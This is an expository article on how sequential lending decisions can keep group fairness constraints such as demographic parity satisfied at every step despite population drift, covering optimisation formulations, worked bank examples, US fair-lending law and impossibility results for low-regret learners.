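# Keeping Group Fairness Constraints Satisfied at Every Step of a Changing Decision Process

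## Repeated decisions, group fairness and changing populations

A group fairness constraint requires some statistic of a decision-maker's choices, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, to be equal across groups of people, usually groups that differ in race or sex. Researchers designed the best-known constraints for a single round of decisions, but a bank takes applications every month, and its applicants change over time as some lose their jobs, some pay off debts, and some default on loans from the same bank. A lending rule that satisfied the constraint in January can therefore break it by June, even if the bank hasn't changed the rule. The methods in this field are designed to keep the constraint satisfied in every round at as little cost to the lender as possible.

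### Two criteria for one round of decisions

Write $G$ for an applicant's group (A or B), $X$ for the credit score, and $D$ for the decision, with $D=1$ for a loan and $D=0$ for a refusal. $Y=1$ means that the applicant is qualified, which in lending means able to repay. Demographic parity holds when the lender accepts the same share of each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equal opportunity, which compares only the qualified people in each group:

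$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

A lender can satisfy equal opportunity and still miss demographic parity by a wide margin. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 800 in A but only 500 in B would repay. A lender with perfect foresight who accepted exactly those 1,300 people would satisfy equal opportunity, at 100 percent in both groups, but would miss demographic parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues criticize demographic parity for this, and also because a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in A and carelessly in B, as long as the approval rates match. Both criticisms are reasonable, but demographic parity is easier to check, which matters a good deal once decisions repeat. The lender only has to count approvals in each group, whereas checking equal opportunity requires knowing which of the refused applicants would have repaid. *Fairness Under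 Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) also connects demographic parity to anti-discrimination law, and a lender with a legal duty may not be free to choose the criterion it prefers.

Both criteria are static. Hardt and colleagues describe theirs as "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision. If all three are yes-or-no variables, that distribution consists of eight proportions, which don't show when the decisions were made or how a loan or a refusal affects the person afterwards. Two banks with the same eight proportions this month get the same verdict, even if only one bank's refusals drive people to payday lenders. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses "static fairness" for approaches that assume a constant environment and judge a decision rule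 from one snapshot.

Most lenders can't achieve exact equality, so the constraint usually includes a tolerance. Let the gap $\Delta$ be the difference between the two sides of the applicable equation. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, count a policy as fair when $|\Delta| \le \omega$ for a small tolerance $\omega$. With $\omega = 0.05$, demographic parity lets the two acceptance rates differ by up to five percentage points.

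### Lending as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of decisions that affect later decisions. It consists of states (the situations a decision-maker can face), decisions, rewards, and transitions, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and decision. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities don't depend on earlier history. In Gohar and colleagues' bank example, the states are income levels, the decisions are accept and reject, and the reward is the bank's profit. A policy gives the probability of a loan for each kind of applicant at each step, and the bank wants the policy with the largest cumulative reward.

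Transitions between states make this problem harder than other repeated choices. A bandit problem has only one state (Reuel and Ma, 2024, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*), so a bad choice lowers the immediate reward but doesn't change the situation for the next choice. A bad loan, however, can ruin the credit record of a borrower who then applies again.

A lender sees an applicant's score but not their ability to repay, so the process is partially observed. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) sets out a lending model of this type, which *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) later built on. In each round, the applicant has a hidden qualification $Y_t$, which generates a score $X_t$. Qualified people tend to score higher, with some overlap, and the spread of scores may differ between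 groups. The lender sees the score and the group $G$ and accepts with probability $\pi_t(X_t, G)$. It gains $u_+$ from a qualified borrower, loses $u_-$ on an unqualified one, and gets nothing from a refusal. By the next round, the applicant may have become qualified or stopped being qualified, with a probability that depends on the old qualification, the decision and the group. The model can describe one random person who applies repeatedly or the average over a whole group. In the second case, the probability that $Y_t=1$ is the group's qualification rate, $\alpha_t$.

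The lender can't observe $Y_t$, so it uses the probability that someone with a given score is qualified. If the lender ignores fairness and future effects, a loan is profitable on average when that probability exceeds $u_-/(u_+ + u_-)$. For example, if a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, the threshold is 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, the probability depends on the group's qualification rate as well as on the score. Suppose a score is twice as common among qualified people as among unqualified ones. If the group's qualification rate rises from 50 to 80 percent over time, the probability that a person with that score is qualified rises from 2/3, which is below the threshold, to 8/9, which is above it.

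Models differ in what the lender learns after making its decisions. Deng and colleagues assume that the training data show who was qualified. Valdrighi and colleagues study a version in which the lender observes repayment only for people who got a loan. These outcomes are called selective labels, and they are much closer to the data a bank has.

### Where drift comes from and what it changes

Outside drift is change that would happen whatever the lender decided, while decision-driven drift is change caused by the lender's decisions. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call these exogenous and endogenous drift. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, describe both in lending, where applicants change their features or give up applying in response to the lender's policy, and outside economic trends also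 affect them.

Decision-driven drift is the less familiar idea because the usual theory of machine learning rules it out. *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that this theory assumes a model's predictions cannot alter the process that generates the data. Fybish and Susnjak give the counterexample of a bank whose scoring model rates an applicant as risky. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet. The applicant then defaults, which makes the model look accurate.

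Drift from either source can change who applies, how scores relate to qualification, or what people want.

| What changes | Outside drift | Decision-driven drift |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A factory closes and its former workers start looking for loans | People whom the lender has turned down stop applying |
| How scores relate to qualification | A recession makes people with a given score default more often | A high interest rate causes defaults among people with a given score |
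| What people want | Mortgage rates rise and homeowners lose interest in refinancing | Years of card offers turn customers away from instalment loans |

People's preferences matter less to a lender than to a news site. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) describes a simple case in which readers' interests change while the available articles stay the same.

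The rows of the table overlap. Suppose a recession lowers a group's qualification rate, but scores are distributed as before among qualified people and among unqualified people. This is label shift. It changes the mix of scores among applicants and, by the Bayes calculation above, the meaning of each score, which is the probability that an applicant with that score is qualified. Covariate shift also changes the mix of scores, but each score keeps its meaning. *What Changed?* (2026) recommends retraining a model when the meaning of its inputs has changed, and reweighting or collecting more data when only the mix has changed, since retraining then wastes labels.

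Finding the cause of drift is harder than noticing it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that both sources of drift can operate at once and that ordinary drift detectors cannot tell them apart. In American consumer credit, for example, the 2020 forbearance on federal student loans marked delinquent loans as current, and the New York Fed found that the median credit score of borrowers who had recently been behind rose by 74 points. Their finances need not have improved by that much. Federal Reserve data (2024) show that the share of subprime borrowers fell faster during the pandemic and that, from 2021, delinquency rose across the range of credit scores.

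The St. Louis Fed's *The role of credit scores* (2023) hypothesized that outside forces, namely government support and unusual spending patterns, had pushed scores up, so a high score no longer implied the financial stability it once did. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* instead attributes the rise to lenders taking on more risk. Cards issued in 2021 reached an 8 percent delinquency rate in just over two years, against about four years for cards issued in 2016, and older cards saw no similar rise. This is evidence against a general decline in people's finances, but it is compatible with the St. Louis hypothesis, because inflated scores could be why lenders approved people they would once have refused. Looser approval also need not involve any drift in the population, since the same people may have been applying all along.

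### Fairness at every step as an optimisation problem

Deng and colleagues posed the problem with exact equality at each step, and Valdrighi and colleagues give a version with a tolerance:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\Delta_t| \le \omega \ \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $R_t$ is the lender's reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The gap $\Delta_t$ is a difference between probabilities, so a small branch that approves six of ten applicants from A and four of ten from B in one week has not necessarily broken the constraint. The constraint is stepwise because it must hold for every $t$. An aggregate constraint, on totals or averages, could let a good month make up for a bad one.

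The policy affects both the reward and the gap, now and later, because today's loans help determine who is qualified at the next step. A far-sighted lender can give up some profit now to steer the population towards a state in which the constraint costs less. Zhang and colleagues instead model a myopic lender, which maximises each round's profit under the constraint without considering later rounds.

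Why not solve the problem for today's applicants and keep the answer? Asiaee and Aryan supply the arithmetic. If a rule accepts a share $q$ of a group's qualified people and a share $f$ of its unqualified people, then

$$P(D=1 \mid G) = \alpha_G\, q_G + (1-\alpha_G)\, f_G$$

Suppose the rule accepts 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people in both groups, and 60 percent of each group is qualified. Each group's acceptance rate is then 56 percent, so the gap is zero. If a recession lowers only group B's qualification rate, to 40 percent, B's acceptance rate drops to 44 percent and the same rule produces a gap of 12 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a fixed rule can satisfy demographic parity before and after such a shift only if it cannot tell qualified from unqualified people, or if the two groups' qualification rates change in one exact proportion. In this example,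 the rates would have to change by the same number of points.

The lender's own decisions can have a similar effect without a recession. Suppose again that 60 percent of each group is qualified, and that after a refusal 70 percent of qualified people stay qualified and 20 percent of unqualified people become qualified. In A, a loan raises those figures to 90 and 40 percent; in B, it makes no difference. After one round, the qualification rates are 61.2 percent in A and 50 percent in B, and the acceptance rates are about 57 and 50 percent, a gap that already exceeds a tolerance of five points.

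Equal opportunity still holds in both examples, since the rule accepts 80 percent of the qualified people in each group. This assumes that qualified people's scores keep the same distribution, which real events can change. In 2026 the New York Fed reported on 3.6 million borrowers in default on federal student loans, whose scores had dropped 91 points on average. Some of them could presumably still repay a car loan. If such people are more common in B, a fixed cut-off now rejects a larger share of qualified applicants in B than in A. Chen and colleagues found signs of the wider problem in US census data. An income predictor trained on a state's 2014 records could become less accurate and further from demographic parity when they reused it on records from 2018.

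Solving the problem again every month helps only partly. The population may have changed since the data was collected, and each one-month solution still ignores how this month's loans affect next year's applicants. Zhang and Liu (2020) warn in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms* that such a solution can even leave a group worse off than having no constraint would. A lender could in principle plan all $T$ steps in advance if it knew the transitions and they never changed. Deng and colleagues assume that the transitions stay fixed but that the lender has to learn them. Their setting therefore allows for drift caused by the lender's decisions, but not for an unforeseen recession.

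### Regret and cumulative violation

A lender that learns while it lends makes some mistakes that lose money and some that are unfair, and researchers keep a running total of each. Regret is the benchmark policy's total reward minus the learner's. If the benchmark would earn 100 a month and the learner earns 90, 95 and 99, its regret after three months is 16. Deng and colleagues' benchmark is the best policy that satisfies the constraint, chosen with full knowledge of the transitions. When decisions change the population, the comparison must account for the different applicants the benchmark would have faced after making different loans. The choice of benchmark also matters when outside conditions change, because a learner can match the best fixed policy and still do poorly if no fixed policy suits both a boom and a recession.

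Cumulative violation adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds the tolerance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\left(|\Delta_t| - \omega,\ 0\right)$$

If the tolerance is five points and the monthly gaps are 8, 3 and 6 points, the total excess over the tolerance is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 points. The month with a gap of 3 counts as zero, so it doesn't offset the other two. Definitions vary. Deng and colleagues, for example, average the absolute gap over the steps of an episode and allow no tolerance in the measure.

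A typical theorem shows that such a total grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, a total of 10 after 100 steps becomes 100 after 10,000 steps, and the average per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This guarantee is weaker than the stepwise constraint in the optimisation problem, because the lender may exceed the tolerance in every one of the early months, and later compliance does not change the decisions already made about people who applied in those months.

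## Parity at each step or over the whole sequence

A lender can satisfy demographic parity every month and still accept one group far more often than the other over the year. Suppose that 1,000 people from each group apply to Elm Bank in a year with two phases. Money is tight in phase 1, and the bank accepts 20 percent of the applicants from each group. In phase 2 it accepts 60 percent from each. But 800 of group A's applicants come in phase 1 and 200 in phase 2, while 200 of group B's come in phase 1 and 800 in phase 2. The numbers of loans are

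$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 800 + 0.6 \times 200 = 280 \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 800 = 520$$

The gap is zero in both phases, but over the year the bank accepts 28 percent of A and 52 percent of B.

Only the timing of the applications produces this difference. If the bank accepts a share $r_1$ of both groups in phase 1 and a share $r_2$ of both in phase 2, the gap in the totals is

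$$\left|(0.8\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2) - (0.2\,r_1 + 0.8\,r_2)\right| = 0.6\,|r_1 - r_2|$$

Elm Bank can therefore have exact parity in each phase and in the totals only if its acceptance rate stays the same all year. Even with a tolerance of five points on the totals, a bank that keeps parity in each phase could change its acceptance rate by only about eight points between phases. To equalise the totals at 40 percent and still lend more freely in phase 2, the bank could accept 35 percent of A's applicants and 20 percent of B's in phase 1, then 60 percent of A's and 45 percent of B's in phase 2. A's acceptance rate would then be 15 points higher than B's in both phases.

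A process can also satisfy parity over the whole sequence while violating it at each step. Suppose Oak Bank gets 500 applicants from each group in each phase. It accepts 60 percent of A and 20 percent of B in phase 1, then 20 percent of A and 60 percent of B in phase 2. Each group ends the year with 400 loans from 1,000 applications, although in each phase one group's acceptance rate was three times the other's. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with vaccines, where the harm of waiting is more obvious. A programme ships 20,000 doses a month for four months. It can send two shipments to country A and then two to country B, or 10,000 doses to each country every month. Both plans deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but under the first, people in B get nothing for two months.

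### What the constraint compares

The table applies the main forms of the constraint to both banks, with gaps in percentage points.

| Form | What must be equal | Elm Bank | Oak Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity at each step | Acceptance rates among that step's applicants | 0, then 0 | 40, then 40 |
| Parity of the running record | Acceptance rates among all applicants so far, after each step | 0, then 24 | 40, then 0 |
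| Parity at set intervals | The same record, but only at the end of each year | 24 | 0 |
| Parity of totals | Acceptance rates over the whole horizon | 24 | 0 |
| Equal long-run returns | Each group's average benefit per step | 0 | 0 |

The case for parity at each step is that the applicants change. An applicant whom Oak Bank refused in phase 1 gains nothing when it accepts more people from the same group in phase 2. The lender also doesn't need a record of past gaps, because it can't use a later gap in the opposite direction to make up for an earlier one.

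The result depends heavily on the length of a step, though, so a lender that can choose its reporting period can sometimes choose the result. Treating the whole year as one step would raise Elm Bank's gap from 0 to 24 points and lower Oak Bank's from 40 points to 0, without any change in either bank's lending.

A running record lets a lender make up for an early gap, which is useful when the gap was unavoidable. Some shields enforce this form of parity. But the longer the record, the less a new gap changes it. Suppose a lender has the same number of applicants from each group every month and has had no gap for 99 months. A gap of 50 points in the hundredth month would add only half a point to the record. Checks at set intervals suit a lender that reports to a regulator every quarter or year, but between checks the lender can still do what Oak Bank does.

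Comparing totals makes sense if a loan is worth the same no matter when the applicant gets it. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, divide a group's total supply, such as its approved loans, by its total demand, such as its applications. For equal opportunity, they count only qualified people in both totals. Their motivating example is a more extreme version of the Elm Bank case. At one step a bank refuses 1 blue applicant and 100 red ones, and at the next it accepts 100 blue applicants and 1 red one. The gap in acceptance rates is zero at both steps, but overall the bank has accepted 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

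Xu and colleagues also object to measures that add up the gaps from each step. If the bank moved its single red approval to the earlier step, red applicants would get as many loans as before, but the gaps would rise from zero to 1 point and 100 points. Such a measure gives the bank a reason to favour red applicants who come at one time over those who come at another, which Xu and colleagues call temporal discrimination. This is a good argument against using the sum of the gaps to measure how a group has done overall, but a less persuasive one against parity at each step. After the move, the bank would accept all 100 blue applicants at the later step and refuse the only red one, who would have a reasonable complaint that the totals don't show.

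### Scoring a history at chosen times

Alamdari and colleagues put several of these forms into one scheme. A status function $U$ records how each party has done so far, such as how many doses each country has received. A filter picks the times $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at which to look, and an aggregation function $W$ turns the statuses at those times into a single score for the history $\tau$:

$$W\big(U(\tau_{t_1}), U(\tau_{t_2}), \dots, U(\tau_{t_k})\big)$$

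Their four notions of fairness differ in when they look:

- Long-term fairness uses only the status at the end.
- Periodic fairness uses the status every $p$ steps, for example every month.
- Anytime fairness uses the status after every step.
- Bounded fairness uses the status whenever some condition holds, for example after each million doses. The name refers to the choice of times and doesn't mean that the gap has a bound.

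All four are scores for a policy to maximise, whereas a constraint is a requirement it must meet. An average over time lets good months make up for bad ones. A minimum over all times depends only on the worst moment, so requiring the minimum of $-|\Delta_t|$ to be at least $-\omega$ is the same as requiring $|\Delta_t| \le \omega$ at all times. This gives parity at each step if the status covers only the latest decisions, and parity of the running record if it covers all decisions so far.

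The order of aggregation also matters. If the scheme first reduces each phase to the size of its gap, Oak Bank scores $-40$ twice, and its favour to A can no longer offset its favour to B. Some people would want the two to offset, so Alamdari and colleagues also allow a score that first adds up each party's advantages and disadvantages over time.

A policy that has to keep a record fair needs access to that record. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, a shop bakes one doughnut at a time, and the server can see who is at the counter but not who has already had one. The current state is not enough to choose a fair action, but the server can fix this by adding each customer's doughnut count to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can do this only if the record has finitely many possible values and a finite-state machine can work out its current value from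 the history. A loan count that can grow without limit fails this test, but a count over 40 months passes.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a middle course in which decisions count for less in the record as they age. For example, if the record shrinks by 10 percent each month and the lender makes at most 10 loans a month, the record never exceeds 100, however long the lender operates. Last month's gap still counts, but one from ten years ago has almost no effect.

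Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach in a lending simulation with two groups and 40 steps. They rewarded a bank for giving the two groups similar numbers of loans and penalized it for missing a 10 percent profit margin. Every method they compared learned to reach the margin. Their own algorithm got the best fairness scores by using each observed step to work out what would have followed if the past record had been different. But the score compares numbers of loans rather than acceptance rates. If group A has twice as many applicants as group B, equal numbers of loans mean that B's acceptance rate is twice A's, so a bank can get a perfect score and still have a large demographic parity gap.

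### Equal long-run returns

A loan that someone can repay is worth more to them than one that ruins them, and a refusal can do lasting damage. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, therefore give each individual a reward of their own, separate from the lender's profit. If $\rho_t$ is the individual's reward at step $t$, their version of demographic parity requires

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\rho_t \mid G=A] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\rho_t \mid G=B]$$

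The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later steps count less. In the simplest case, $\rho_t$ is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, and each sum is a weighted average of a group's acceptance rates.

Elm Bank passes this test because its gap is zero at every step and, as Xu and colleagues point out, the average ignores how many people applied each time. Oak Bank passes if both phases count equally. If phase 2 counts for 90 percent as much as phase 1, the 40-point gaps average out to only about two points. Equal returns are therefore a weak substitute for parity at each step if the reward is just a loan. They are more useful when the reward measures something that builds up over time, such as wealth.

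Wen and colleagues show that some decision processes have no policy that equalises the returns. If the reward depends only on the decision, a fair policy always exists, because the lender can accept everyone with the same probability. The most profitable fair policy may have to decide some cases at random. When the transitions are known and the number of states is finite, that policy can be found in polynomial time by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the process spends in each state with each decision, and the problem is linear because the profit and each group's average reward are weighted sums of those shares. Deng and colleagues' stepwise constraints lead to a harder, quadratic problem.

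In the loan simulation, a refusal could make an applicant less able to repay later, as might happen if the applicant turned to more expensive credit. An algorithm that ignored such effects learned unfair policies, while one that prepared for the worst possible change in the population learned fair policies that earned little. These results support modelling how decisions change people, at least when the model is accurate.

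Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to a lender that doesn't know the transitions or rewards and has to learn them. If $J_G^{\pi}$ is the expected total reward of a person from group $G$ over an episode under policy $\pi$, they require

$$|J_A^{\pi} - J_B^{\pi}| \le \epsilon$$

for every policy that the learner uses, including the early ones. Their algorithm achieves this with high probability while its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It needs a starting policy whose gap is already known to be below the tolerance, because a learner with no information could be unfair in its very first episode. The room between that gap and the tolerance is what lets it experiment. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of limit to each of several tasks.

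Satija and colleagues describe this as fairness at any point in the learning process, but it isn't parity at every time step. If an episode is a year, Oak Bank can repeat its pattern annually and satisfy the constraint every year. As Satija and colleagues acknowledge, a lender can also satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. In their illustration, circles and diamonds try to reach a star on a grid, and the diamonds move more erratically. The fair policy gives the circles slightly longer routes so that both groups take a similar time to arrive.

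*Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the difference in returns between groups using separate terms for differences in their rewards, in the policies applied to them and in the situations they end up in. These terms help a lender distinguish unequal treatment now from unequal circumstances that earlier treatment may have produced, which the difference in returns alone doesn't show.

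A lender can also pursue short-term and long-term fairness together. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reports that its algorithm achieved both kinds of fairness on synthetic and partly synthetic data. The comparison models treated the data from all steps as one static dataset. Even with a demographic parity or equal opportunity constraint, they failed to reduce one or both kinds of unfairness and sometimes made them worse.

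### Legal exposure at each decision

Equal acceptance rates over the whole sequence are a weak justification to offer an applicant who has just been refused. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination against "any applicant, with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under that wording, if Oak Bank refused people in phase 1 because they belonged to group B, it could hardly defend itself by saying it was generous to other members of B in phase 2. But the Act doesn't mention acceptance rates, and the groups' rates can differ in one month without anyone treating applicants differently because of their group.

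Whether such a gap is itself a legal problem depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without a legitimate justification. US credit regulations allowed such claims for decades. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) now provides that the Act doesn't authorise them, effective July 21, 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The CFPB's rule may not survive a challenge that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed in federal court on October 29, as Rouzer describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of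 Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the CFPB's rule should therefore matter most for products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans, and state laws remain in force. New Jersey adopted a broad disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it the following September. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's claim that a challenger needn't show that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. If that reading is right, a short-lived gap could be enough to start a case. The association also says a challenger may rely on census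 figures instead of the lender's own applicants, in which case even perfect parity among applicants at every step might not protect the lender.

When scores are distributed differently in the two groups, a common cut-off usually produces different acceptance rates. The lender can equalise them by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Deng and colleagues' policies have this form by default, although their method also works with one rule for everybody. But separate cut-offs create a different legal risk. If a lender accepts people from B at a score of 600 and people from A only at 620, an applicant from A with a score of 610 is refused the loan because of their group. When the groups are racial, this looks like what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids. The Mortgage Bankers Association relies on this point in arguing that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions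 that federal law doesn't allow.

Special purpose credit programs used to offer a limited way around this, since a lender could restrict them to people who shared a characteristic such as race. The CFPB's new rule prohibits or restricts programs that select customers by race, sex or religion, as Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains. Satija and colleagues suggest that the European Union's AI Act might require a lending system not to discriminate between parts of the population. Such a general duty would leave open whether a lender may use separate cut-offs and over what period it must measure the gap.

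### When low regret prevents equal totals

Elm Bank could have avoided its gap in the totals by keeping its acceptance rate constant. Blum, Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) prove in *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* that a learner may be unable to do this while keeping its regret low. Their results concern fairness over the whole sequence when an adversary controls the order of the cases, so they don't show that fairness at each step is impossible, or that a learner must fail on the milder sequences a real lender might meet.

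In their setting, $T$ people arrive one at a time, and for each person the learner chooses the probability of following each of several predictors. It then observes whether the person was qualified, even after a refusal. A lender with selective labels would not have this information about the people it refused. Regret here is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best single predictor makes, and it is low if it grows more slowly than $T$. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people the learner refuses, so equal opportunity requires it to be the same in both groups.

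The proof for learners that ignore group membership uses only two predictors. The first rejects everyone. The second errs with probability $\beta = 1/4 + \sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, regardless of a person's group or qualifications. Both are fair in every round because each has the same false negative rate in every group: 1 for the first predictor and $\beta$ for the second.

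Each arrival is equally likely to come from A or B. In phase 1, the first half of the sequence, half of A and none of B are qualified. In phase 2, half of A and all of B are qualified. Over the whole sequence, half of each group is qualified.

Only a quarter of arrivals in phase 1 are qualified, so the refuser is wrong a quarter of the time, slightly less often than the screener. A low-regret learner therefore has to follow the refuser in almost every round of this phase. If it followed the screener for more than $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,T$ rounds, it would make over $\epsilon T$ more mistakes than the refuser. The adversary could then send only unqualified people in phase 2, so the refuser would make no further mistakes and the learner could never catch up. Blum and colleagues allow the learner $(1+\epsilon)$ times as many mistakes as the best predictor, but this covers only $\epsilon T/8$ of the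 extra mistakes.

In phase 2, three quarters of the arrivals are qualified, and the refuser is wrong three quarters of the time. The screener will finish the whole sequence with about $T/4$ mistakes. The learner has already made about $T/8$, so to match the screener it can make only about $T/8$ more in the remaining $T/2$ rounds. That requires an error rate of about one quarter, which the learner can reach only by following the screener almost all the time.

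All of B's qualified people arrive in phase 2, when the learner misses about a quarter of them. Half of A's arrive in phase 1, when it misses nearly all of them, and half in phase 2. As $\epsilon$ shrinks and $T$ grows, the false negative rates approach

$$\text{FNR}_B = \frac{1}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{FNR}_A = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{4} = \frac{5}{8}$$

With 8,000 people, each group has about 2,000 who are qualified. The learner refuses about 1,250 of them in A and 500 in B.

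Yet this learner doesn't use group membership, so in every round a qualified person from A has the same chance of acceptance as a qualified person from B would have. As at Elm Bank, the gap arises from a changing acceptance rate and a difference in timing, but here low regret requires the rate to change. The order of arrivals is quite simple, with one fixed population followed by another, although a phase in which nobody in B is qualified is extreme.

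The learner could try to do better by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm, for each group. The algorithm gives each predictor a weight, shrinks that weight after each mistake, and follows predictors in proportion to their weights. With the same 8,000 people, A's copy soon settles on the screener and refuses about 25 percent of A's qualified people. B's copy puts most of its weight on the refuser in phase 1, when the refuser is always right. In phase 2, it takes about 667 people for the refuser's extra mistakes to cancel its lead. By the end, B's copy has refused about half of B's qualified people, so the gap has reversed and B is now worse off than A.

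Blum and colleagues prove that no low-regret learner can avoid this kind of failure on every sequence, even if it uses group. Their proof assumes that A makes up a share $b$ of the arrivals, with $b$ below 49 percent, and that only a small fraction of A is qualified. The adversary sees the learner's probabilities before it decides who is qualified, and the two predictors always refuse and always accept. In a short first phase, nobody in B is qualified, and a person from A is qualified only if the learner is about 99 percent certain to refuse them. A learner that avoids such certainty makes too many mistakes on unqualified people. A learner that doesn't avoid it refuses about 99 percent of A's qualified people. Everyone in B then becomes qualified and nobody in A is, and low regret forces the learner to accept many people from B. The gap in false negative rates can come arbitrarily close to

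$$\frac{0.49 - 0.99\,b}{1-b}$$

This is 36.5 points if A is 20 percent of the arrivals, but only about one point as $b$ approaches 49 percent. The argument doesn't extend to groups of equal size in which half the people are qualified. It also needs a much stronger adversary than the proof for learners that ignore group does, one that can make applicants creditworthy because the bank was about to refuse them, which doesn't happen with real applicants.

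A positive result holds for a different criterion, equal error rates, which requires the overall share of wrong decisions to be the same in each group, whether the mistakes are refusals or acceptances. If every predictor satisfies this criterion, running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each group approximately satisfies it too, even when an adversary also controls which group arrives next. In the long run, each copy's error rate is close to that of the best single predictor for its group. Every predictor has the same error rate in both groups, so the best rate is also the same, and the two copies end up with nearly equal rates. The guarantee holds only after enough people have arrived. For two predictors and a tolerance of five percentage points, the proof requires about 10,000 people from each group at the fastest learning rate it allows.

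This result requires a separate copy for each group, which is a problem if the law forbids a lender to use group membership. Blum and colleagues show that a single copy for everyone can be right almost always in A and wrong almost always in B. The adversary alternates between the groups and changes which predictor is right each time it switches from A to B, so the learner keeps applying to B what it has just learned from A. Equal error rates also permit very unequal treatment. If half of each group deserves a college place, an admissions officer who admits all of one group and none of the other is wrong half the time in both, and so satisfies the criterion.

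Learners that track change better lose the guarantee, even with a separate copy for each group. These learners aim to match a benchmark that may switch predictors partway through, which is useful when the population drifts. Blum and colleagues' adversary presents group A first and always makes the learner's favoured predictor wrong, so the learner errs at least half the time. For group B, one predictor is right for a long stretch and then the other is. Each predictor has the same error rate on both groups, but a tracking learner adapts to the switch and makes few mistakes on B. The gap between the groups' error rates can approach 50 percentage points. Ordinary multiplicative weights would be wrong about half the time in both groups, which keeps the error rates nearly equal. It is fairer only because it makes more mistakes on B, with no benefit to A.

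## Measuring the gap with few cases and missing outcomes

The learner in Blum and colleagues' proofs finds out after every decision whether the person was qualified. A lender often doesn't find out, and it also has to estimate the two probabilities behind the gap $\Delta_t$ from the month's applications. If the constraint must hold every month, the lender needs a new estimate every month, because last month's estimate describes last month's applicants.

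### Sampling error in one month

Suppose $n$ people apply from each group and the lender accepts about half of them. If the applicants are independent, the 95 percent margin of error on the demographic parity gap is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} \approx \frac{1.39}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 applicants per group, the margin of error is about 10 points. Halving it requires four times as many applicants, and a two-point margin requires about 4,800 per group.

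These margins are large compared with a tolerance of five points. With 200 applicants per group, a lender whose true gap is zero would measure a gap above five points in about one month out of three, and would almost certainly appear to break the constraint at least once a year. A lender with a true gap of 10 points would appear to comply in about one month out of six. No single month's figure could confirm compliance, because the interval around it is 20 points wide and the tolerated range, from −5 to +5, is only 10. Even with a measured gap of zero, confirming compliance would require about 770 applicants per group.

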